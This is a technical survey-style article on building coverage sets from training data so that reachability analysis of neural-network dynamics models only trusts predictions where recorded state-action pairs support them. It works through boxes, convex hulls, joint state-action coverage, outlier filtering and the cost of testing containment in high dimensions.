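# Turning training data into coverage sets for reachability analysis of learned dynamics

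## What a coverage set is and why a reachability check needs one

A coverage set is the region of states and actions where recorded data support a learned model of a dynamical system. Engineers use such models to predict how a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant will behave. To prove that the system stays safe, they use reachability analysis, which computes every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. A model learned from recordings is reliable, at best, near those recordings, but a reachability computation can follow the model's predictions far away from them. With a coverage set, an engineer can check at every step whether the computed states and actions are still in the region the data support.

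### Learned dynamics, closed loops and reachable sets

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. The action u is the list of commands it receives at that moment. The real system moves to its next state x⁺ by an unknown rule x⁺ = f(x, u). Learned dynamics approximate this rule with a function g, often a neural network, which engineers fit to many recorded transitions so that g(x, u) is close to the observed next state. Each recorded state and its action form a state-action pair z = (x, u), which is a point in the joint space of all such pairs. With n state variables and m action variables, this space has dimension d = n + m.

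A controller is a rule u = π(x) that picks the action from the state. Putting it into the model gives the closed loop x⁺ = g(x, π(x)), where the next state depends only on the current one. This is easy to simulate from any one starting state, but we can't simulate every possible starting state. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys methods that propagate whole sets of states instead of single states. The computation begins with a set R₀ that contains every possible initial state. It then finds a set R₁ that contains g(x, π(x)) for every x in R₀, finds R₂ from R₁ in the same way, and continues to the last step of interest.

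Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed. Althoff and colleagues explain that, for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, also called an outer approximation, which is a simpler set guaranteed to contain the true one. An over-approximation can still prove safety, because if it does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true set.

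Neural networks made this harder. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes early methods that put a box around the output of a neural controller. They often overestimated badly, partly because the true output sets are seldom box-shaped. Later tools compute much tighter bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents one that handles neural dynamics and neural controllers together, has been tested with up to 72 dimensions, and runs fast enough for a robot to replan with it while moving.

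### Where the data stop

The guarantee for such a set applies only to the learned model g. Shen and Chou define the reachable set for planning as the states reachable under the predictive model, and when that model is learned, a propagation method can enclose only those states. Whether the real system f stays in the set depends on how closely g matches f. Manganaris and colleagues list reliance on highly accurate models as a fundamental limit of set propagation, and add that most of its successes come from small, simulated robotic systems.

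A neural network returns a prediction for any input, and the prediction doesn't indicate whether the training data contains a thousand samples near that input or nothing like it. A reachability tool bounds the network's output equally rigorously in both cases.

In an invented example, a cart's position x changes at each step by half the commanded action u, but the motor saturates, so commands above 1 act like 1 and commands below −1 act like −1. An engineer records transitions with x between −5 and 5 and u between −1 and 1. Over that range the rule g(x, u) = x + 0.5u is exact, and a fit will find it. The engineer then attaches the controller π(x) = −x and computes where the cart can be one step after starting anywhere between 3 and 4. The tool returns the interval from 1.5 to 2, which is the exact reachable set of the model, but the real cart ends up between 2.5 and 3.5. The two intervals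 do not overlap, although the model has zero error on every sample and the reachability computation is correct.

The situation in the example is fairly common. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that controllers built for performance often operate at the limits of the permitted inputs, while the data may come from exploratory inputs recorded before the controller existed.

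Most measured cases of the failure come from optimisation, where a search procedure looks for the input with the best outcome predicted by a trained model. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026) uses a neural network in place of a fluid-dynamics simulation to score sensor layouts. Gradient search on the network drifted into sparsely sampled layouts, where the predicted scores were systematically too high. In preliminary runs, the gap between the network's score and the simulation's was −0.11, enough to make the chosen layout useless. Optimisers tend to move into such regions because a favourable error looks like an improvement. A reachability tool has no such tendency, so this evidence may overstate how often a reachable set will enter regions where the model predicts badly. But it applies fully to a controller tuned against g, because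 the tuning is itself an optimisation over the model.

A closer parallel comes from motion planning, where *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) compared a planner that stays within a region around the training data with one that does not. The test used 70 random start and goal pairs in a simulated two-dimensional system. Under feedback control, the worst deviation from the plan was 0.199 with the restriction and 15.21 without it. The restriction may not explain all of the difference, because the unrestricted planner also skipped a check that a correcting action exists at each step.

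A bound on the model's error needs a region in which it applies, and that region has to lie around the data. Suppose the distance between f(x, u) and g(x, u) is at most ε. Enlarging every predicted set by ε is sound wherever this bound holds, but engineers can measure the error only at their samples. To extend the bound to a new pair (x, u), they must assume something about how fast the error changes from point to point. The bound that Knuth and colleagues derive from such an assumption grows with the distance to the training data. In the cart example, the error is zero at every sample and 1.5 at u = −4, so an ε computed from the samples alone would be zero and would miss the error at u = −4.

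### The coverage set and the containment test

A coverage set is a set C in the joint space, built from the training samples, inside which an engineer takes the data to support the model. The reachable set R_k contains only states, so the engineer must turn it into a set of pairs before comparing it with C. The joint reachable set at step k is

J_k = {(x, π(x)) : x ∈ R_k},

which collects the pairs at which the closed loop evaluates g on the way to step k + 1. The containment test is the check that J_k ⊆ C, with no part of J_k sticking out.

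For the cart, C could be the box with x between −5 and 5 and u between −1 and 1. Under the controller π(x) = −x, the joint reachable set at the start is the line segment from (3, −3) to (4, −4). This segment lies wholly outside C, so the test fails and the engineer knows to disregard the predicted interval from 1.5 to 2. With the gentler controller π(x) = −0.2x, the segment runs from (3, −0.6) to (4, −0.8), which is inside C, and the predicted interval from 2.7 to 3.6 matches where the real cart goes. The prediction is correct because the model happens to be exact there. Lying inside C does not prove that a model is accurate, since a poorly fitted model can be wrong even among its own training data.

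*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), which optimises the shape of an aircraft together with its manoeuvres, requires the model to be valid only at the states and actions along the current optimal trajectories. Requiring validity over the system's whole operating range would rule out good designs because of conditions that no manoeuvre visits, while a list of conditions fixed in advance could miss some that the manoeuvres do visit. The containment test follows the same reasoning, but for sets of trajectories instead of single ones.

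Data-driven reachability analysis estimates the reachable set itself from recorded trajectories, often with a probabilistic guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare several ways to obtain such a guarantee in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. A coverage set, by contrast, describes where the data lie and does not predict where the system will go. Both approaches are tied to the distribution that produced the data, which is a weakness because a controller designed later can take the system out of that distribution. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes this weakness in the guarantees of earlier methods.

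Several shapes can serve as C. A box sets a lower and upper limit on each coordinate. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the samples. A zonotope is the set of points you get by adding to a centre any linear combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball, the set of points z with (z − c)ᵀQ(z − c) ≤ 1 for a centre c and a positive definite matrix Q. A union of balls or boxes has a small ball or box around each sample or group of samples. A sublevel set contains all points where a fitted function h is at or below a threshold.

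### Which of the two sets may grow

Software usually has to simplify both sets before it can compare them, and the result is reliable only if each set is simplified in the right direction. Suppose the tool replaces J by a larger set J′ and C by a smaller set C′, and finds that J′ ⊆ C′. Then J ⊆ J′ ⊆ C′ ⊆ C, so the original containment holds as well. If either replacement goes the other way, J′ ⊆ C′ no longer guarantees J ⊆ C. The reachable set therefore needs an outer approximation, and the coverage set needs an inner one, a simpler set that lies within the original.

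Making C too large is a more serious error than making it too small. If C is too large, the test approves steps that no data support, which voids the safety argument. Had the engineer rounded the cart's box up to actions between −5 and 5, the controller that saturates the motor would have passed. If C is too small, the test raises false alarms, which lead to collecting more data or using a more conservative controller. With a box cut down to actions between −0.5 and 0.5, the test would have rejected the gentle controller, whose predictions were right. C can also be so small that it is useless. If C is empty, the test never approves an unsupported step, but only because it rejects every step.

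The rule is easy to break out of habit. Reachability software uses outer approximations throughout, and Althoff and colleagues list merging several sets into one hull among its standard ways to reduce computation. Many of the same shapes are used to represent both reachable sets and coverage sets, so an engineer building C will have a routine at hand that wraps a simple shape around a complicated one. That routine is correct for a reachable set, but it can enlarge a coverage set to include states the data don't cover, and the check can then pass when it should fail.

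Choosing C also requires a judgement that computing R_k does not. R_k approximates a definite set, the states the model can reach. The training data, however, are finitely many points with no volume, and any region that fills the gaps between them includes pairs that nobody recorded. The engineer therefore has to judge how far around each sample the data support the model. An inner approximation stays inside the region chosen this way, but does not make the judgement any sounder.

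### Where the idea comes from

Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, trace the idea of a validity domain to Courrieu, who in 1994 proposed describing a neural network's domain of validity by the convex hull of its training points. Process engineers adopted the idea because they use fitted models to choose operating conditions for chemical plants. In *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, a report on research from 2004 and 2005, Kahrs and Marquardt defined a validity domain for hybrid models, which combine physical equations with fitted parts. They called this domain essential for successful process optimisation. Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, built a validity domain into the controller of a simulated column. Outside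 the domain, the controller fades out the neural network and relies on simplified physics. If the network predicts well in a newly visited region, the controller extends the domain to include it.

Research on optimisation over trained models uses the same idea, usually under the name "trust region". *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) motivates it by noting that optimal solutions tend to lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow, and that predictions generally get worse away from the data. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) found that only a few papers in the field took such regions into account. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) proposes a domain in a larger space than that of the model's inputs alone. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint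 Learning (DCL)* (2026) confines its search to the convex hull of the samples, and notes that this kind of trust region differs from the classical one in nonlinear optimisation.

In 2020, Knuth and colleagues introduced a "trusted domain" for robot motion planning, a set of state-control pairs around the training data inside which a model-error bound holds. Of these precursors, it is the closest to a coverage set for reachability analysis, because it concerns dynamics and covers states and actions together. But the planner, like the optimisers, tests one candidate point at a time. A reachability check has to establish that infinitely many pairs all lie in C, which can be hard even when the shape of C makes a single point easy to test.

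## Preparing the data: why states and actions must be covered together

The simplest description of a training log is the smallest and largest value of each state and action variable. Checking a new state and action against these limits takes a few comparisons. But the limits don't show which actions were taken in which states, and a model can be badly wrong about a state and action that each appear in the log but never together.

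### Two logs and the gaps between them

An engineer records log A from a system with one state variable x and one action u while a feedback controller pushes the state towards zero. The states fill the interval from −1 to 1, and the actions follow u = −x + e, where e is a random disturbance with |e| ≤ 0.2. On a plot of u against x, the state-action pairs fill a sloping band that is 0.4 high at every x, so its area is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The actions range from −1.2 to 1.2, so the product of the two ranges is a rectangle of area 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, six times the area of the band.

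Now the engineer wants to verify a gentler controller, π(x) = −0.5x, over the same states. Its actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the controller passes a test against the rectangle. But the pair (x, −0.5x) lies in the band only if |−0.5x + x| ≤ 0.2, which means |x| ≤ 0.4. At every state with |x| > 0.4, the controller picks an action that never occurred with that state in the log.

How much this matters depends on the real system. Suppose the true next state includes a term (x + u)³ that the fitted model lacks. In log A, |x + u| never exceeds 0.2, so the term is at most 0.008 in magnitude and can be mistaken for measurement noise. At x = 1 and u = −0.5, the term is 0.125, more than fifteen times as large.

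More data may not help. The engineer records log B over the same states with u = x + e and pools it with log A. The new band slopes the other way and also has area 0.8. The two bands overlap in a small diamond of area 0.08, so together they form an X of area 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.08 = 1.52 inside the same rectangle as before. Log B doesn't cover any more of the controller −0.5x, which still runs between the arms of the X once |x| is above 0.4.

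A statistical check on the pooled data can be misleading. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measure how much the action varies once the state is known. They prove, for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, that if this variation is small, a model can fit the log closely and still be far off about actions missing from the log. If e is spread evenly, the variance of the action at a given state is about 0.013 in log A. Pooling in an equally large log B raises the average to about 0.35, because most states now occur with two very different actions. This helps for a linear system, since two points determine a line, but it doesn't determine what a neural network fitted to a nonlinear system will predict between the arms.

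Researchers deciding where to trust a learned model therefore tend to assess state-action pairs. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, count a pair as familiar only if recorded pairs are dense enough at that point. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a region on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The experiment applied the same 32 actions at every state on a grid, in the simulator and in five successive models. The one-step error was below 0.01 for every tested pair inside the trusted region. The models were also accurate well outside the region, so the region was conservative, at least on this small task.

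### What a fixed controller needs

A fixed controller needs coverage only of the pairs (x, π(x)) it produces, which make up its graph. The joint reachable set J_k is the part of this graph that lies over R_k. The graph of π(x) = −x runs along the middle of log A's band, so the log covers this controller's pairs for every x between −1 and 1, even though it fills only a sixth of the rectangle. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) represents the graph as a separate set, called the "state-input map", and combines it with a set describing the open-loop system to obtain the closed loop.

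For linear systems, very few samples on the graph can be enough. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives an example with two state variables, one action and only two recorded transitions, which are enough to find a stabilising controller but not to identify the system. Both recorded state-action pairs lie on the graph of u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂. Because the system is linear, they determine the next state for every pair on that graph, but not for pairs off it. For a nonlinear system, however, the samples have to lie close to every part of the graph that the test uses.

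If the action depends on more than the state, the same state can occur with different actions, so the set of pairs is no longer the graph of a function. A tracking controller, for example, adds a correction to a planned action, and the size of the correction depends on how far the system has drifted from the plan. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, warn that a large correction can take the total action far from those in the training data. The test then has to include every action the controller might apply at each state.

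Reachability methods can also use separate ranges for states and actions. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) bounds a network's output over a box of states combined with a box of actions. For π(x) = −x and states between 0.5 and 1, the smallest such box has a corner at (1, −0.5), which is outside log A's band. The test would therefore wrongly flag a controller that never leaves the middle of the band. This error is conservative, because the box enlarges J rather than C.

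### Next states that have no action yet

If the controller isn't fixed, a predicted next state x′ can't be checked against C directly, because C contains state-action pairs and the action at x′ hasn't been chosen yet. Knuth and colleagues' 2020 planner, which builds a tree of possible motions by trying random actions, splits the check into two parts. It accepts x′ provisionally if at least one action would form a covered pair with it. When it later extends the tree from x′ with a particular action u′, it checks the pair (x′, u′) and discards the action if the pair isn't covered.

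With log A, the provisional check accepts every x′ between −1 and 1, because the action −x′ is always available. It accepts x′ = 0.9, even though the controller −0.5x gives the pair (0.9, −0.45), which is outside the band. When the controller is fixed, the engineer can compute π(x′) from x′, so they can skip the provisional check and test the actual pairs. The provisional check is still useful for finding states in R_k that have no covered action. No controller can pass the test at those states, so the engineer needs either more data or a way to keep the system out of them.

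Looking one step ahead may not be enough for a planner. Kang and colleagues point out that a covered pair can lead to a state from which the system will later leave the data, whatever actions follow. Their Lyapunov density model scores each pair by the lowest data density the system will pass through if later actions are chosen to keep that minimum as high as possible. Their example is a two-variable linear system that spirals away from the origin if left alone. When the recorded actions are random and centred on zero, the system can stay indefinitely in only a very small part of the densely covered region, but it can stay in most of that region when the data come from a stabilising controller with added noise.

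### When separate ranges do no harm

In a follow-up on noisy systems with fewer actions than states, *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) define the trusted domain as the product D_x × D_u of a set of states and a set of actions. Their planner checks the two sets separately. For a CrazyFlie, a small quadrotor, D_x and D_u are unions of balls around the recorded states and the recorded actions, respectively. For log A, this method would give almost the same rectangle, because the recorded states fill one whole interval, the recorded actions fill another, and a product combines every recorded state with every recorded action, however finely it outlines each set.

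The CrazyFlie stayed within the predicted tracking error on all 60 flights, so the product form caused no visible problems. The fitted model was linear, and a linear model can remain accurate for new combinations of states and actions if the real system is nearly linear. But the samples used to bound the model's error also came from recorded flights, so they could not be used to detect errors at combinations that never occurred in those flights.

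Taking the product of a state set and an action set is harmless if the engineer draws the actions independently of the states and over their full range, because every action can then occur at every state. Two of the three test systems in the 2020 paper by Knuth and colleagues meet this condition. In the two-dimensional system, the states come from an L-shaped region and the actions from a square, so the right set is the product of the L and the square. The two state variables still have to be kept together, since separate ranges for them would fill in the missing corner of the L. For the simulated quadrotor, the samples are spread evenly over a box of states and a box of actions. The third system is a robot arm, whose data come from an expert's trajectories and small random perturbations around them. These state-action pairs lie in a tube around the trajectories, so most of a product of ranges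 would contain no data.

Logs from real machines seldom meet the condition. Drawing a new random action at every step comes close to meeting it. But if the software holds each action for a second, the machine picks up speed in the direction of the action, and the recorded speeds and actions become correlated. Most operating logs come from machines under feedback control, where the action depends on the state. Another drawback of random actions is that they can fill a large region in which an unstable system cannot stay, as the spiralling system of Kang and colleagues illustrates.

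### Choosing what goes into each pair

The action in each pair should be the one the machine applied, which may differ from the one the controller commanded. For the cart with the saturating motor, all commands above 1 produce the same action, so a log with commands up to 5 covers a narrower range of actions than the commands suggest. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* computes its predictions from the applied inputs. If C contains applied actions, the containment test has to apply the motor's limit to the controller's output. Otherwise, it will compare a command of −4 with a set that ends at −1. Commands can also work if the model, C and the controller all use them, but the relation between command and action can change, for example when the battery weakens, and the commands alone will not show this change.

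Some models predict the next state from several past states and actions, often because the latest state doesn't reveal a delay or a slow actuator. Each point in C then has to contain the model's entire input. For a drone with ten state variables and four actions, a model that uses the last three steps needs points with 42 numbers instead of 14. If C contained only the latest state-action pair, a pair could pass the test even if the steps before it were unlike any in the training data.

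Including history in the state also makes separate ranges worse, because successive states are close together. If x lies between −1 and 1 and changes by at most 0.1 per step, the possible pairs of successive states fill an area of 0.39, while separate ranges cover a square of area 4. The reachability computation has to propagate the same extended state, or it can pair a present state with a past that did not lead to it. In a related construction for the Jackal, a wheeled robot, Knuth and colleagues (2022) treat the commanded velocities as part of the state and use their rates of change as the actions.

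### Removing outliers

A single false reading can make a coverage set much larger. If one sample in log A wrongly records an action of 5, the area of the rectangle grows from 4.8 to 12.4. Chou and colleagues suggest that, depending on how the data were collected, it may be worth filtering out samples that lie far from the bulk. The filter can also remove genuine rare events, such as emergency stops. Removing them only causes false alarms, but these will come in the situations where the engineer most wants an answer.

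Knuth and colleagues filter by model error instead of distance. They build the trusted domain only around samples whose error is at most a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. They tune this number by hand, and it ranges from 3 to 8 across their experiments. Removing a sample with a large error discards evidence that the model is poor at that point, but the domain may still cover the point if neighbouring samples remain. The error bound in the 2020 paper guards against this by using the largest training error among all the samples in the region, including any that were filtered out.

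### Scaling and the choice of norm

Many coverage sets depend on the distance between a new pair and the recorded ones, which mixes quantities with different units. The pair (1, −0.5) lies about 0.21 from the band of log A, so it is outside a tolerance of 0.05. If the engineer stores the action in a unit 100 times as large, −0.5 becomes −0.005 and the distance falls to about 0.003. The pair is now within the same tolerance, although nothing physical has changed.

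A common remedy is to divide each variable by its typical spread. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* does this with prediction errors, dividing each component by its standard deviation. Outliers have to be removed before the spread is computed, since a false reading inflates it. The samples and J_k must also have the same scaling.

Directions in which the data vary widely may have little effect on the dynamics. For example, a small change in steering may affect the next state more than a large change in position. Lin, Chou and Berenson (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds*, learn a distance between samples z and z′ of the form (z − z′)ᵀP(z − z′), where the matrix P sets the weight of each direction. Training makes this distance small between samples that are far apart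 in the original space but have nearly the same dynamics. If a direction has no effect on the dynamics, its weight should fall to zero. For a wheeled robot on a uniform floor, this should happen to position, so a coverage set using this distance would not need samples from every part of the room.

A variable that matters can look irrelevant if the log has no data from the places where it has an effect. The Jackal's test area had a patch of artificial rough terrain, where position did affect the motion. If the data had come only from smooth floor, position would have looked irrelevant, and C would have extended across the rough patch.

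The choice of norm, the rule for combining the differences into one distance, matters more as the dimension grows. The Euclidean norm, which the 2020 and 2021 planners use, limits the combined deviation, while the maximum norm lets every variable deviate by the full tolerance at once. In 12 dimensions, a pair that deviates by the full tolerance in every variable is about 3.5 times the tolerance away in Euclidean distance. If the engineer also assumes a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the model's error can change per unit of distance, that constant has to use the same scaling and norm.

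### Data with no thickness

If e is zero in log A, every pair lies on the line u = −x, and the covered area is zero. Suppose the true rule is x⁺ = x + 0.5u. Every recorded transition then satisfies x⁺ = 0.5x, so the model g(x, u) = 0.5x fits perfectly while ignoring the action. Under the controller −0.5x, the real system moves to 0.75x, but the model predicts 0.5x. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes the same failure in models that infer actions from observations. If the policy behind the data is deterministic, such a model can reproduce the data without using the action. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves a related result about states, that all linear systems that fit a sufficiently informative experiment agree on the part of the state space the experiment can reach but can differ arbitrarily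 outside it.

Linear identification has a standard test for this problem, which uses a matrix of the recorded states and actions with one column per sample. As *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) explains, this matrix must have rank n + m if the effect of the action is unknown. Data on the line u = −x fail because their matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. But the test is too weak for a coverage set, because data on the curve u = −x³ have rank 2 and still fill no area. A better check is to predict the action from the state with a flexible model and measure how much of the action's variation remains unexplained on held-out samples. For log A the disturbance e remains, while a noiseless feedback law leaves almost nothing, whether it is linear or nonlinear.

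Adding a margin around the line gives C some volume and lets the software run, but it extends C in exactly the direction where the log has no data. The usual remedy is excitation, a deliberate disturbance added to the action during recording. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) analyses a case in which a fixed feedback gain hides parameters that matter for control, and a suitable probing term reveals them. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) draws the excitation from a user-designed distribution.

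*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that, for a class of linear models, a controller of sufficiently high order or delay makes the data informative for identification without a probing signal. But this result concerns the parameters of a linear model, and it doesn't guarantee that the state-action pairs spread out enough to support a nonlinear one.

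Data can also be flat because of how the log encodes a variable. If a log stores an angle as its sine and cosine, the two numbers lie on a circle, and no disturbance can move them off it. The engineer should build C in terms of the angle itself, taking care where it wraps around.

The size of the disturbance sets the width of the band. To cover the controller −0.5x out to |x| = 1 with data recorded around u = −x, the disturbance has to reach 0.5. Recording with u = −0.5x + e centers a band of the original width on the new controller's graph. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) similarly collects new trajectories with the latest policy in every round of training. On a physical machine, this means running a controller before anyone has verified it. Gradually increasing the disturbance around the old controller reaches the same pairs more cautiously.

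## One box or one convex hull around all samples

The simplest coverage set is the bounding box of the samples, which in d dimensions has 2d limits regardless of the number of samples. Schweidtmann and colleagues report that most earlier publications restrict the inputs of fitted models to such a box, although data from industrial plants rarely fill it.

The containment test takes 2d comparisons. A set lies in a box exactly when its range in every coordinate stays within the limits, so a tool can replace J by its bounding box before the test without causing false alarms. The drawback is that C can be much larger than the region the data fill. On log A the box has area 4.8, six times that of the band the pairs fill, and such factors multiply in higher dimensions. If a machine has seven state variables and seven actions, with each state-action pair correlated as in log A and independent of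 the others, its joint space has 14 dimensions. The bounding box then has 6⁷, or about 280,000, times the volume of the region the data fill.

### Two descriptions of a convex hull

The convex hull follows correlations that the box ignores. It consists of all weighted averages of the samples, so a pair z belongs to it exactly when there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N with

λᵢ ≥ 0, Σλᵢ = 1 and Σλᵢzᵢ = z.

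This description is called the vertex form. Finding the weights means solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that standard solvers handle quickly. This one has N unknowns and d + 1 equations.

The facet form describes the same hull by its flat faces, or facets. Each facet gives an inequality a·z ≤ b, where the vector a points outwards. Stacking these inequalities gives Az ≤ b. Checking whether a pair lies in the hull then takes only multiplications, additions and comparisons.

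On log A, once the samples fill the band, the hull is exactly the band, which has area 0.8 and is defined by the four inequalities −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −0.2 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.2. With fewer samples the hull is slightly smaller. Brunel (2017), in *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets*, notes that if the region the samples came from is convex, the hull never extends beyond it. The hull is then an inner approximation, which is what a coverage set needs. In high dimensions, the missing part shrinks slowly as samples are added. For a region with a smoothly curved boundary, the missing share of the volume falls like n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Halving it takes about three times as many samples in two dimensions and about 180 times as many in 14.

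### Testing a whole set against the hull

If a zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ encloses J, the facet form gives a short exact test. Over the zonotope, a·z is largest when each coefficient is +1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive. The zonotope is therefore inside the hull exactly when

a·c + Σ|a·gᵢ| ≤ b

for every facet.

For x between 0.5 and 1 on log A, the controller π(x) = −0.5x gives (x, u) pairs that form a line segment. This segment is a zonotope with centre c = (0.75, −0.375) and a single generator g = (0.25, −0.125). For the facet x + u ≤ 0.2, the vector a is (1, 1), so a·c = 0.375 and |a·g| = 0.125. Their sum, 0.5, exceeds 0.2, so the segment correctly fails the test. For π(x) = −x over the same states, both terms are zero for this facet, and the segment satisfies all four inequalities. A box around these last pairs would again give a sum of 0.5, a false alarm caused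 by bounding x and u separately.

Checking whether C contains J can be much harder when C is in vertex form. Because the hull is convex, J is inside if all its corners are, and checking each corner takes one linear programme. This works well if J has few corners, but a zonotope with p independent generators has 2^p. That is 16,384 corners for p = 14 and more than four trillion for p = 42, the dimension of the joint space for the drone model with three steps of history. No known method avoids this growth in every case.

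Converting the samples to facet form makes the test easy again, but the number of facets can grow like N^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Random data are kinder than the worst case. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples*, give the expected number for N samples from a standard Gaussian distribution as approximately

(2^d/√d)(π log N)^((d−1)/2)

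when N is large. For 10,000 samples in six dimensions this is about 120,000 facets, whereas the worst case grows like N³ = 10¹². A computer can handle 120,000 inequalities. For 100,000 samples in 14 dimensions, however, the formula gives tens of trillions.

### Keeping the description small

One remedy is to choose a list of directions in advance. For each direction a, the engineer sets b to the largest value of a·zᵢ among the samples, which takes one pass through the log. If the list contains only the coordinate directions and their opposites, the result is the bounding box. Adding (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives the exact band for log A.

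In general, though, this polytope contains the hull and may be larger, so it simplifies C in the unsafe direction. A bound in Brunel's survey implies that, if the hull fits in a ball of radius R and every unit vector is within ε of a listed one, the polytope extends at most 2Rε/(1 − ε) beyond the hull. Moving every facet inwards by that distance therefore corrects this, giving a set inside the hull. On log A with ε = 0.05, the shift is about 0.16 from each side of a band only 0.28 wide, so nothing would remain. A finer list of directions solves this in two dimensions, but in six dimensions the standard estimate of how many are enough, (3/ε)^d, is already 47 billion at ε = 0.05.

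Dropping samples is safer, because the hull of a subset always lies inside the full hull. Removing samples that are not vertices doesn't change the hull. In low dimensions, this can shorten the data log considerably. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) gives a bound of order (log n)^(d−1) on the expected number of vertices for n points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional cube.

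*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* instead uses column generation, in which the solver starts with a small subset of the samples and adds one vertex of the full hull at a time until no other sample would improve the solution. In the paper's synthetic experiments, the running time hardly depended on the size of the dataset. The same approach can decide whether a single pair is in the hull. If the pair is outside the current subset's hull, the solver finds a direction that separates the two. If no sample lies as far in that direction as the pair, the pair is outside the full hull. Otherwise, the solver adds the farthest sample and repeats the test. Column generation makes each linear programme smaller but doesn't reduce the number of corners to check.

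### Empty space inside the hull

The hull fails when the engineer pools log A with log B, which was recorded around u = x. The outermost samples of the two bands lie at the corners of the rectangle with x between −1 and 1 and u between −1.2 and 1.2, so the hull is the entire rectangle, which is also the bounding box. The data fill only 1.52 of its area of 4.8, leaving more than two thirds empty. The controller −0.5x now passes at every state. At x = 1, its pair (1, −0.5) is a weighted average of (1, −0.8) from log A and (1, 0.8) from log B, with weights 0.8125 and 0.1875, so it is in the hull even though the nearest recorded pair is about 0.21 away.

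Schweidtmann and colleagues call membership in the hull necessary but not sufficient for a model's validity, because the hull cannot show holes, gaps between clusters or inward-curving edges. They therefore examine the data with persistent homology before choosing a shape. This method connects samples that lie within a given distance of each other, increases the distance, and records which clusters and holes persist over a wide range of distances. If there are separate clusters or holes, they fit a one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained only on valid samples. Otherwise they use the hull. Applying this procedure to the pooled logs would lead to the hull, because the X is a single cluster and the empty wedges between its arms are open to the outside, so they do not count as holes.

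If the engineer knows which log each sample came from, a separate hull for each log recovers both bands exactly. When the origin is unknown, *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* proposes clustering the samples and building a hull around each cluster. Clustering by distance might not separate logs A and B, because their bands cross in the middle.

A false reading inflates the hull as well as the box. In log A, a false reading of u = 5 at x = 0 would add a triangle of area 4.8 to the hull, increasing its area from 0.8 to 5.6. Brunel describes the k-hull, a variant that replaces the largest value of a·zᵢ in each direction with a lower-ranked one, so a few extreme samples cannot set the boundary. The k-hull lies inside the ordinary hull, so using it can only shrink the coverage set, which is safe, but it is even harder to compute in high dimensions.

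### New samples outside the hull

In high dimensions the hull can also be far too small. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d samples, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of the samples tends to zero as d grows.

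*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) shows that, for any fixed dimension d, fewer than √(α·2^d) random points in a ball are all vertices of their convex hull with probability greater than 1 − α. For 42 dimensions and α = 0.01, this bound applies to logs of up to about 209,000 samples. With 99% probability, such a log has no interior samples to discard.

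Filling the ball takes far more samples. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) gives the number as roughly d^(d/2), or about 100 million in 14 dimensions. For a cube or a simplex, the number grows only exponentially with d. Balestriero and colleagues state the 1988 theorem as if new samples fell inside the hull once N exceeded 2^(d/2)/d. In 14 dimensions that would be about nine samples, but a hull needs at least 15 points to have any volume. Only the other half of their statement is usable, that new samples fall outside the hull when N is below the threshold.

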